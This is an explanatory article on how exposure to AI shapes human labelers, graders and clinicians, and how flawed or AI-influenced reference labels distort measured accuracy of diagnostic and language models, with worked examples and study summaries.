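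In the EduPanel study, one researcher set the "true" score for each video after reading the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and EduPanel's commentary. Measured against those scores, EduPanel's average error was 0.55 points. Dong and colleagues recognised that the commentary could have influenced the scores, so they made a second reference without AI by averaging the twelve blind ratings after dropping the highest and lowest. Against that average, EduPanel's error was 0.85 points, about the same as the typical expert's. The measured benefit to experts of seeing EduPanel's scores also shrank, from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on which AI-free reference the researchers used. The experts' ability to detect planted errors barely changed.

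The AI-free reference is not necessarily better. In a video about meiosis, the kind of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel flagged the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one admitted to lacking the knowledge to judge it. Dong and colleagues found at most 16 scores where the program seems to have identified something the group had missed. The researcher also hadn't simply copied the program's scores, since the final scores differed from them in 47% of cases. An adjudicator who reads an AI's comments can therefore both correct real mistakes and favour the AI, and the final scores alone don't show how much of each happened.

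*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) reports a related problem with knee X-rays. The labelers were 51 secondary-school students, standing in for the untrained workers some companies use. For each of 50 images, a student decided whether the knee showed osteoarthritis, saw the answer of a deliberately mediocre AI, and decided again. According to the labels in the images' public dataset, the AI led students to correct 184 wrong answers and abandon 59 right ones.

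A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing those labels. They graded 23 of the 50 as showing doubtful signs of disease. Most of the AI's apparent benefit came from these 23 images. On the other 27, judged by the panel's grades, the AI helped 61 times and did harm 40 times. The model had been trained on labels from the same dataset, so on doubtful knees it was mainly moving students towards the labels used for such cases in that dataset. The panel's grades are not a firm standard either, because its members agreed only slightly better than chance when they first used the full five-grade scale.

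### Habits that outlast the AI

The best-documented case from a working clinic concerns Mandy Rickard, a nurse practitioner at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. She treats children with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition caused by a blockage in the urinary tract, and reads their ultrasounds for signs of a blockage that may need surgery. Some children then have an invasive nuclear scan. Rickard also labeled data for an AI model that predicts how severe a case is, and oversaw the model during a silent trial. *The silent trial* explains that in such a trial, a model makes predictions about new patients, but the clinicians treating them don't see the results, so the predictions can't affect care.

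Rickard nevertheless found that she could guess how the model would classify an ultrasound. Over three years, the share of children she sent for the nuclear scan fell from 80% to 58%, according to SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*. Her team described the case in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2024 and called it "induced belief revision". They distinguish between changes that come from collecting and labeling the data and changes that come from repeatedly seeing a model's inputs and outputs. Either kind would be a borrowed habit, because it affects decisions the clinician makes without seeing an AI answer.

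These figures come from one clinician, with no comparison group. The hospital attributes the drop to the model and says she changed nothing else about her practice, but three more years of experience might have made her more selective anyway. The figures also cover only her decisions. Judging whether she was right would require knowing whether any child who went without the scan had an obstruction.

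Even if the change was entirely good, and fewer children had a needless invasive test, it would still spoil a comparison of the clinician with the model. Suppose the model on its own would send 55% of children for scans without missing any obstructions. It would spare 25 children in every hundred compared with Rickard's original 80%, but only three compared with her later 58%, and a hospital might reasonably conclude that it wasn't worth buying. The comparison would understate the model's real benefit because some of that benefit would already be present in the group meant to show what happens without AI.

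Using her judgement as the reference standard would cause the opposite error. If she has learned to classify ultrasounds as the model does, her labels will agree with it more often, and the model will look more accurate than it would against the labels of a colleague who had never encountered it. If she had learned one of the model's mistakes, neither comparison would reveal it. Rickard's team recommends limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under study, especially where one person provides most of the care.

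Clinicians can also start to judge cases the way a model does before anyone knows whether the model is reliable. The hydronephrosis model performed well on its developers' initial data, but no better than chance at predicting obstruction in the first patients of the silent trial. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. The model's performance recovered after the developers corrected for these differences.

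*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) describes experiments in which people picked up an AI's errors. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease by deciding which of two colours was more common in an image. A fictitious AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 images but was always wrong about the other ten, which had one particular mix of colours. In the first experiment, volunteers with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of those ten images, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In another, 100 volunteers classified 60 images with the AI and then 25 without it, and they kept making its errors on the later images.

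Lack of practice can't explain this, because every volunteer had just passed a practice round and the images followed a simple rule. The experiment is the cleanest test so far of whether people adopt an AI's bias, but the volunteers were not clinicians and had no prior knowledge to check the AI's advice against. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a later set of experiments, found that volunteers picked up less of the bias if they had first read a warning about AI errors. Even with the warning, those who had used the AI made more errors than people who had never had it.

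These results fit those of the novices who learned to diagnose lung cancer with AI and later did better without it than others did. Both groups kept some of what the AI had shown them, but the novices' model was useful, while Vicente and Matute had built theirs to be wrong about one kind of image.

Doctors can keep following a false pattern suggested by an AI even when their patients' outcomes contradict it. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes two experiments in which an AI wrongly told physicians that some patients were highly sensitive to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well for everyone, and in the other it worked for nobody. The physicians could see who recovered, but they still gave the treatment more often to the patients the AI had picked out, and judged it more effective for them. Because the AI's classification was part of the task, this is evidence of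 how AI influences physicians while they can see its output. It also suggests how a mistaken habit could survive in a clinic where the evidence against it is available every day.

### When the labeler has lost the skill

The labeling experiments do not test whether lost skill makes labels worse. Marzahl and colleagues' experts could find many of the missing cells when they worked alone, and Vicente and Matute's volunteers knew the rule.

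A researcher could compare the labels of specialists who have used AI for years with those of colleagues who have hardly used it, but such colleagues are hard to find in specialties where AI is routine. They may also differ in other ways, such as working in smaller hospitals or being close to retirement.

A related problem affects people who have never done the task without AI. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) studied 20 people who used a language model to rate the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. Without labeling any tweets first, the participants wrote instructions for the model, looked at its labels and revised the instructions until they were satisfied. They then labeled tweets by hand, and the researchers compared these labels with the model's. Only nine of the 20 had brought the model closer to their own judgement. The participants had formed that judgement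 while reading the model's labels, so it too was AI-exposed. The researchers recommend that people label at least a small set by hand before they start.

### People who grade language models

Companies that build language models also buy professional judgement, often in the form of a preference rating. A grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. A common method assumes that the chance of a grader preferring answer A to answer B is

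P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

A grader has a 50% chance of choosing either of two answers with equal scores, and about a 73% chance of choosing an answer that leads by one point. The company fits the scores to the graders' choices, so each choice works as a label. It then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. If many graders share a mistaken preference, such as for a confident answer over a correct but hesitant one, the reward model that assigns the scores will learn it.

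For specialised questions, companies may ask an expert to write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. A doctor might award points for asking about a patient's other medicines and deduct them for recommending a dangerous dose. People or another model then mark answers against the list. An oversight in a rubric can do more damage than a single bad rating because it affects every answer marked with that rubric.

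AI can influence a rubric before anyone uses it. Dong and colleagues began with 24 criteria for teaching videos and kept ten. They dropped several because their AI judge gave nearly every pilot video top marks on them. The pilot videos were good, so the judge may have been right. But they would also have dropped a criterion if the judge had been too lenient on it.

Because expert grading is expensive, many answers get only one grader. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel reviewed AI advice from 1,469 clinic visits and could consult Kenya's national treatment guidelines. A second panelist, who couldn't see the first one's scores, graded a random 10% of the cases. That is enough to estimate how often reviewers disagree, but only one person graded each of the remaining cases.

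Some paid workers hand such tasks to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked a few dozen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of the summaries, they estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. Writing text leaves traces that a researcher can analyse, but a grader who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and then clicks on "A" leaves very few, and the company would record the chatbot's preference as a human one. In the labeling experiments, by contrast, the researchers always knew who had seen an AI's answer.

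Graders who consult a chatbot may approve bad answers, but familiarity with AI can also make graders harsher. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared ChatGPT's advice about medicines with that of physicians. They were not supposed to know which was which, but they could reliably tell, possibly because they had used chatbots. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, tested how beliefs about a text's source affect its grade by giving 60 translation students two translations and telling half the students the wrong source for each. Students who thought a translation came from AI trusted it less, rated it more cautiously and edited it more heavily, even when the quality was equivalent. A grader who recognises a chatbot's style may therefore mark down a good answer.

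Professional graders may be better than crowd workers at resisting a wrong suggestion, but the evidence is mixed. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions about mammograms misled radiologists at every level of experience. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether people who know a subject well would have followed GPT-4 as readily as their online workers did. In these experiments, researchers deliberately showed people an AI's answer, so the results don't show how often doctors or lawyers consult a chatbot while grading. A company that wants to know would have to watch how they work, since their grades alone are unlikely to reveal it.

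## How do weaker labels distort the test of a new model?

A developer who scores a diagnostic model against a reader's labels treats the reader as right whenever the two disagree. If the model finds a tumour that the reader overlooked, the finding counts as a false alarm. If both overlook it, the model gets credit for correctly clearing the patient. Mistakes in the labels can therefore lower or raise a model's score, depending on whether the model makes the same mistakes.

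### A worked example

Suppose a hospital's AI reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. It finds 80 of the tumours and raises no false alarms, so its true sensitivity is 80%. A skilled reader working without AI finds 90 of the 100, and she is just as likely to catch a tumour the AI missed as one it found. She therefore labels 72 of the 80 tumours the AI found and 18 of the 20 it missed. Measured against her labels, the AI found 72 of 90 tumours, so its sensitivity is still 80%, although eight of the tumours it correctly found now count as false alarms.

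A second reader accepts everything the AI marks and finds only 4 of the remaining 20 tumours. Her labels are slightly less complete than the first reader's (84 tumours instead of 90), but they make the AI appear to have found 80 of 84, or 95%.

The developer then tests a successor that finds the same 80 tumours and ten more. The second reader labeled only two of those ten, so the successor scores 82 out of 84, or 98%, and the other eight count as false alarms. The measured improvement is about 2 points, although the true improvement is 10, and a buyer who dislikes false alarms might prefer the old model.

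A successor that makes different mistakes scores even lower. Suppose it finds all 20 tumours that the old AI missed, but only 70 of the 80 that the old AI found. It also finds 90 in total, but it matches only 74 of the second reader's 84 labels, so it scores seven points below the old AI despite finding ten more tumours.

| Labels used in the test | Old AI | Successor with ten extra finds | Successor with different misses |
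|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Skilled, independent reader | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Reader who accepts the AI's finds | 95% | 98% | 88% |

### The formula

The sensitivity that a test reports is called the apparent sensitivity. It depends on five familiar quantities: the share of cases that are diseased (*p*), the true sensitivities of the model (*M*) and the reader (*R*), and the rates at which the model (*f*) and the reader (*g*) wrongly mark healthy cases as diseased. These last two are 1 minus each one's specificity. Two further terms, *c* and *k*, stand for shared errors:

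apparent sensitivity = [*p*(*MR* + *c*) + (1 − *p*)(*fg* + *k*)] / [*pR* + (1 − *p*)*g*]

If the model and the reader err independently, the share of diseased cases that both find is *MR*, and *c* is any share they both find beyond that. Similarly, *k* is the excess share of healthy cases that both wrongly mark. For the reader who accepted the AI's finds, *c* = 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.84) = 0.128. She and the AI miss the same 16 of the 100 tumours, whereas they would both miss only about three if their errors were independent.

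When *c* and *k* are zero, the formula is a weighted average of *M* and *f*. A useful model is more likely to mark a diseased case than a healthy one, so the average can't exceed *M*, and it falls well below *M* when a disease is rare and the reader raises false alarms. If the skilled reader in the example had also labeled 18 of the 900 healthy scans as tumours, the AI would have appeared to miss all 18, and its measured sensitivity would have dropped from 80% to 67%. A reader's independent errors usually make a model look worse than it is. A positive *c* or *k* raises the result, and a large enough one makes the model look better than it is.

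*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for the case where the two tests' errors are independent, and notes that this assumption is reasonable if the tests work by different mechanisms. That might hold for a biopsy and a scan-reading model, but it is less plausible for a radiologist and a model looking at the same faint shadow. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test finds only half of the true cases but raises no false alarms. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% then appears to have a sensitivity of 80% if the two tests' errors are independent, and 96% if they are moderately correlated.

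Statisticians can sometimes estimate the true figure from a flawed test. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, compared two methods for doing this. In one case, a test for precancerous cells in people with HIV appeared to have a sensitivity of 65% when researchers scored it against a biopsy, but the biopsy found only an estimated 74% of cases. The better of the two methods put the test's sensitivity at 89%. However, both methods assume that the test's errors are independent of the biopsy's, and both gave wrong answers in simulations where the errors were linked. The better method would therefore leave the false 95% unchanged for the reader who accepts everything the AI marks.

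Choosing a different accuracy measure doesn't solve the problem either. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated the effect of faulty reference labels on a range of popular measures and found that all of them could mislead. One was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend because it counts every kind of right and wrong answer. When the reference labels were bad enough, a classifier no better than a coin toss could score fairly high on it.

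### Label errors that make a model look worse

Certified graders in a nationwide Chinese screening programme for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, labeled photographs of patients' retinas according to whether the patient needed a referral. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, ran an AI model on 736,083 of these photographs. An earlier version of the model had a sensitivity of 92.5% in the laboratory, but the version they tested had a sensitivity of only 79.6% against the programme's labels.

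Ophthalmologists who knew neither answer then examined a sample of the photographs on which the model and the graders disagreed. The graders were wrong about 560 of the 880 photographs that they had marked as diseased and the model had cleared. They were much more reliable when they had cleared a photograph and the model had flagged it, with 140 errors in 2,710. These error rates imply that about 1.2% of the labels in the whole collection were wrong. Correcting them raised the model's measured sensitivity to 92.1%.

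A few errors had a large effect because the disease was uncommon. By the study's figures, roughly 5,900 photographs were falsely labeled "diseased". They made up under 1% of the collection but 13% of all the "diseased" labels, and each one counted as a miss by the model. Many of these patients were severely short-sighted, which can change how the retina looks. The model's extra false alarms have another explanation, because correcting the labels raised its specificity only from 91.6% to 92.1%, still below the 98.5% it reached in the laboratory.

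The corrected sensitivity may still be too high. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, because any errors the model shares with the graders are in the cases where they agree. Wang and colleagues checked some of those cases and found that the graders and the model were both wrong about 2.5% of 200 photographs they agreed were diseased and 0.1% of 1,000 they agreed were healthy.

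The second figure reflects a single photograph in the sample, but the whole collection had over 630,000 agreed healthy ones. Applying both rates to the whole collection would reduce the sensitivity from 92.1% to between 90% and 91%. A sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of five shared misses in 1,000, which would reduce the sensitivity to about 85%. These graders had labeled the photographs before the model read them. Graders who had worked with the model for years might share more of its misses, and a check of the disagreements wouldn't find them.

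Labels made by an older AI can also make newer ones score too low. MedCalc-Bench is a test in which language models calculate clinical risk scores from patients' notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts and then computed the answers with scripts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes an audit in which at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or belonged to questions that could not be answered from the notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, a different blood measurement. Leading models from early 2026 scored 16 to 23 points lower against the old labels than against their replacements.

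Physicians calculated the answers for 50 of the cases, usually without seeing either label. Their answers matched the original label in 10 cases and the replacement in 37. This is good evidence that the replacements are better where the two labels differ. But the researchers had picked cases with especially large disagreements, so the 80% mismatch with the original labels is not an estimate of the error rate across all of them. Another limitation is that only one physician worked on each case.

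The replacement labels also came from an AI. They were produced by five runs of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an answer was usually kept if at least four runs agreed. According to the audit, all five runs could misread a scoring rule in the same way. If the newer models under test misread it too, some of their 16 to 23 points come from agreement between AI systems rather than accuracy. The physicians' check can't show how many, because it covered only cases where the old and new labels conflicted.

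Some sets of expert labels have fewer errors. *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, a study of Japanese case reports, describes a similar check of 200 randomly chosen cases. Eight needed a corrected label, mostly because the labelers had left out part of an expression, and the researchers concluded that their models might be slightly better than measured.

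### Label errors that a model can learn

Errors in the training labels can go unnoticed when the test labels contain the same errors. In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, Cook and Klawa (2025) deliberately corrupted the labels used to train an image-recognition model. When they put the same errors into the validation data, which developers use to check a model's progress, the model continued to score well even with up to 25% of the labels wrong. They don't name the dataset and give few figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. Klawa also works for a labeling company, which has an interest in persuading customers to pay for careful labels. But the finding is what one would expect, because a model that repeats an error is marked correct when the validation label contains the same error.

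Suppose a quarter of the test labels are wrong. A perfect model will then score about 75%. If the errors are random, no model can predict them. But if they follow a rule, such as labeling every faint tumour as healthy tissue, a model trained on similar labels can learn the rule. It could then score 100% while being right only three-quarters of the time, and the test would rank it above the perfect model.

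An audit of well-known test sets found signs of this with naturally occurring errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten collections of images, text and audio. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample in the largest collections. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure was about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs long used to compare vision models.

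Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it greatly changed their ranking on the mislabeled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first with the original, wrong labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models are better at learning the original labelers' systematic mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabeled images made up 9% of the test instead of about 3%.

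The study corrected an image's label only when workers agreed with the alternative that the algorithm proposed, and for ImageNet that proposal came from ResNet-50's predictions. The corrected labels could therefore favour ResNet-50 and similar models, which may partly explain why ResNet-18 came first and ResNet-50 second. The study doesn't discuss this possibility. The same pattern appeared in a second image collection, but there too the proposals came from a model related to those that did well.

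### Experts disagreed before AI arrived

None of these tests ever had a perfect standard. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a project in which three retina specialists independently labeled 499 photographs of the eye and agreed on only 329. They settled the other 170 by taking turns explaining their reasoning and revising their labels, for up to 15 rounds. Foody cites expert disagreement of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images.

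Disagreement of this kind tends to make new tests look worse than they are. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* considers the common case where the results of both the new test and the reference test depend on experts' unreliable interpretations. Without a correction for this, estimates of the new test's sensitivity and specificity are too low.

Some researchers doubt that expert labels capture what makes an expert good. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, mostly practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy but performed disappointingly in the hospital's own trials. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included part of the scalp.

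The managers first asked whether the tools' makers had used well-qualified labelers, but later began to question the labels themselves. The labelers for a mammography tool had judged each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, to make the comparison with the AI fair. A radiologist who did that with a real patient would be committing malpractice. The managers also discovered that they had, as one of them said, "no gold standard" and couldn't say how accurate their own readings were.

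Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels recorded experts' answers but left out the practices experts use to cope with uncertainty. The trials don't quite prove this. The hospital scored most of the tools against one or two of its own radiologists, so some of the poor results may have come from differences in convention between hospitals. The managers still pursued three of the tools further, including the one for brain tumours, because they considered their existing method of measuring tumours even worse.

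Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every ground truth is a human construction. They reject the ideas that experts are always right and that they neutrally record facts. In one example, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators then merged the types into five, and a new model reached 92%. The right number of types depends on what a mission planner needs to know, so neither set of labels is correct in itself. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results. Their argument is more convincing for terrain types than for tumours, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can show that a radiologist was wrong.

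Accurate labels don't guarantee a useful test. Spencer's *Decoupled learning among medical trainees and artificial intelligence* draws on 13 months at a Chinese eye hospital where trainees labeled images for AI projects. The trainees came to label as accurately as specialists, and the models they trained matched specialists in testing. But the trainees couldn't diagnose the same diseases in real patients, and most doctors found the AI of little use in the clinic. People can evidently label well without being able to diagnose patients, so a doctor whose clinical work has suffered might still be a good labeler, particularly after some training in labeling.

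### What a loss of skill adds

When experts are already this inconsistent, losing a little more skill hardly matters in one situation, when a reader becomes equally likely to overlook any tumour, obvious or faint. The model's measured sensitivity stays about the same, but more of its correct finds are counted as false alarms. This makes the model look worse, so someone may investigate.

But she is more likely to lose the ability to find faint tumours than obvious ones, and models often miss the faint ones too. Suppose there are 100 tumours, 60 obvious and 40 faint. An AI finds all the obvious ones and 20 of the faint ones, so its true sensitivity is again 80%. The reader initially finds all the obvious ones and 30 of the faint ones, and her chance of finding a faint tumour is the same whether or not the AI found it. She labels 90 tumours, of which the AI has found 75, so its measured sensitivity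 is 83%. After eight years of reading scans with AI, she finds only 10 of the faint tumours. She now labels 70 tumours, of which the AI has found 65, so its measured sensitivity rises to 93%.

The AI's score has risen by ten points because the reader no longer labels most of the tumours that it misses. The AI hasn't changed, and the reader hasn't copied it or even seen its answers. Improvements also become harder to see. A successor that finds 32 of the faint tumours has a true lead of 12 points over the old AI. The reader's original labels would have shown a lead of 10 points, but her later ones show only 4.

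No published study seems to have tested whether this happens. Testing it would require knowing whether professionals lose skill mainly on the cases that are also hard for AI.

If it does happen, a developer who orders fresh labels for each new version would have trouble telling whether a higher score came from a better model or weaker readers. Scoring an old version against the new labels would help separate the two, because its score should change only if the cases or labels have changed.

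The usual label checks would also miss much of the problem. They save experts' time by concentrating on disagreements, and readers who have all stopped noticing the same faint sign won't disagree about it. Northcutt and colleagues' audit suggests how much such checks can overlook. Experts examined ImageNet photographs that the audit's algorithm had not flagged and found problems with 16% of the labels, often because a picture fitted more than one label. That raised the estimated share of faulty labels from 6% to nearly 20%.

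## Which AI errors go unnoticed and unreported?

A model's maker learns about many of its faults from the people who use it. The radiologist who labels scans for a test also reads scans for patients. She might notice that the AI has missed a tumour, correct the report and perhaps tell the hospital or the maker. If she stops noticing such errors, the hospital and the maker receive fewer complaints, and the AI seems to be improving.

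The number of error reports is the product of four numbers:

error reports = cases × AI's error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases a year and gets 5% of them wrong. The staff notice 60% of those 500 errors and report half of the ones they notice, so the maker receives 150 reports. If the staff later notice only 30%, the maker receives 75 reports, although the AI still makes 500 errors. The maker would also receive 75 reports if the AI made half as many errors, or if the staff still noticed 60% of the errors but grew tired of filling in forms and reported only a quarter of the ones they noticed.

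| What changed | Wrong outputs | Noticed | Reported | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 500 | 300 | 150 | 200 |
| The AI's error rate halves | 250 | 150 | 75 | 100 |
| Staff notice half as many errors | 500 | 150 | 75 | 350 |
| Staff report half as many of those they notice | 500 | 300 | 75 | 200 |

Falling vigilance can also hide the fact that an AI is getting worse. If the error rate doubled to 10% while the share of errors people notice fell to 30%, the maker would still receive 150 reports. Nobody can calculate the error rate from the reports alone, because they don't show what share of errors people notice.

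Error reports are also a skewed sample of the errors, because people can only report mistakes they notice. A developer who sets priorities by complaints will fix the obvious mistakes first and may never hear about the faint tumours the system missed.

An error rate of 5% is plausible for AI that writes medical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences by Asgari and colleagues, who found rates of 1.47% for invented information and 3.45% for omissions. They judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These rates are per sentence, so a whole note is more likely to contain an error than a single sentence is.

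### When a wrong draft gets a signature

Doctors who correct an AI's draft before signing it often have no reason to file a report as well. A company can still learn from their corrections by comparing the drafts with the signed versions. But this method treats every draft a doctor signed unchanged as correct.

In the example above, suppose the staff fix every error they notice. At first they correct 300 of the 10,000 drafts and sign 200 wrong ones, so the company measures the AI's accuracy as 97%. When they notice only 30% of the errors, they correct 150 drafts and sign 350 wrong ones, and the measured accuracy rises to 98.5%, though the true accuracy is still 95%. In the archive, the 350 wrong drafts look the same as the 9,500 that the AI got right.

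A professional may edit an AI draft and still leave an error in it. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or left out something important enough to put the patient at risk. Three-quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *pros and cons of ai patient portal messages* reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal properly with each error, and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. These figures imply that at least a fifth of the physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in, so a company would be wrong to take their edits as a sign of careful checking.

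Doctors may be more careful with real patients, or more reluctant to use the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI's drafts and edited nearly all of them before sending. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed, which doesn't show whether they changed the parts that were wrong.

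Clinicians catch some factual mistakes in AI-drafted notes. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often corrected names, doses and details of tests. They also turned paragraphs into lists and moved material between sections, so a company that learns from their edits has to separate corrections from stylistic preferences. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is missing. A doctor who remembers the conversation can do that, but someone reading only the draft has little evidence that anything was left out.

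Sign-offs on images raise the same problem. In *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer*, Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, retells a scenario from a machine-learning conference paper in which physicians confirm an AI's readings and the AI then learns from their confirmations. Beger says the scenario is constructed and does not describe data from a real radiology department.

### Experiments with wrong advice

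Researchers can estimate what share of errors people notice by planting errors in the advice they receive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ordinary medical references and recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

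About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed ones. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of the errors because they include three patients for whom both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those patients, the physicians with flawed advice made the correct diagnosis only about 62% of the time for the other three. But the gap overstates how many physicians the errors misled, because the trial had no group without AI. A physician who spotted an error and rejected the recommendation still had to find the right diagnosis alone, while the other group could read it on the screen.

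This trial shows that 20 hours of AI training are not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports that the training made no difference, but the trial couldn't have shown that, because every participant had received it.

An earlier American experiment did measure how clinicians performed without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Jabbour and co-authors gave 572 clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients with breathing failure. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, below their baseline without AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly help.

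*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had radiologists read 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed an abnormality and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the AI missed something, the readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking also showed lower fixation rates, which suggests that the radiologists searched those images less thoroughly. Radiologists who also missed the abnormality would have had no error to report, because as far as they knew the AI was right.

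In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions misled the 27 radiologists at every level of experience, though experience helped somewhat. Sánchez recounts that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct and about 20% when they were wrong, while the most experienced dropped from 82% to 46%. There was no real AI, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a computer.

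### Rare errors

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a good AI would make. The AI was wrong about nearly half of Chen's mammograms and 12 of Dratsch's last 40. *AHRQ*, a US health agency, warns in a brief on AI that people monitor an automated system less closely when it is highly reliable. If so, staff might notice a smaller share of an AI's errors in a clinic than in these experiments, because they would rarely encounter one.

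However, a trial with a more realistic error rate found little harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without an AI, which was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 32 readings, the pathologists were less accurate with the AI than without it, and 12 of those met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

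This suggests that good specialists can resist most of a good model's errors. The count of 12 leaves out cases that the pathologist would also have got wrong without the AI. The AI's error did no extra harm to the patient in those cases, but nobody would have reported it either. The number of unreported AI errors can therefore be larger than the number of errors that AI causes people to make.

Wrong answers can be more convincing when they come with a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model that cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. But when the model was wrong, the physicians resisted its answer 92% of the time if the answer had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one.

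The physicians themselves judged whether a cited source supported the answer. Those already inclined to believe the model may have read the source more generously, so the effect can't be attributed entirely to the citation. The finding is still worrying for error reporting, because makers increasingly add citations so that users can check the answers.

### Does expertise protect people?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong AI advice misled members of the public much more than it misled doctors. In the study, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. Each saw 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar pictures or an explanation written by a language model.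 When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points among people who saw only the answer and confidence, and by 21.1 points among those who also saw the written explanation.

The study also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of diagnosing a skin disease from a photograph. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy. MIT's own news article, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, said that clinicians had caught the AI's errors.

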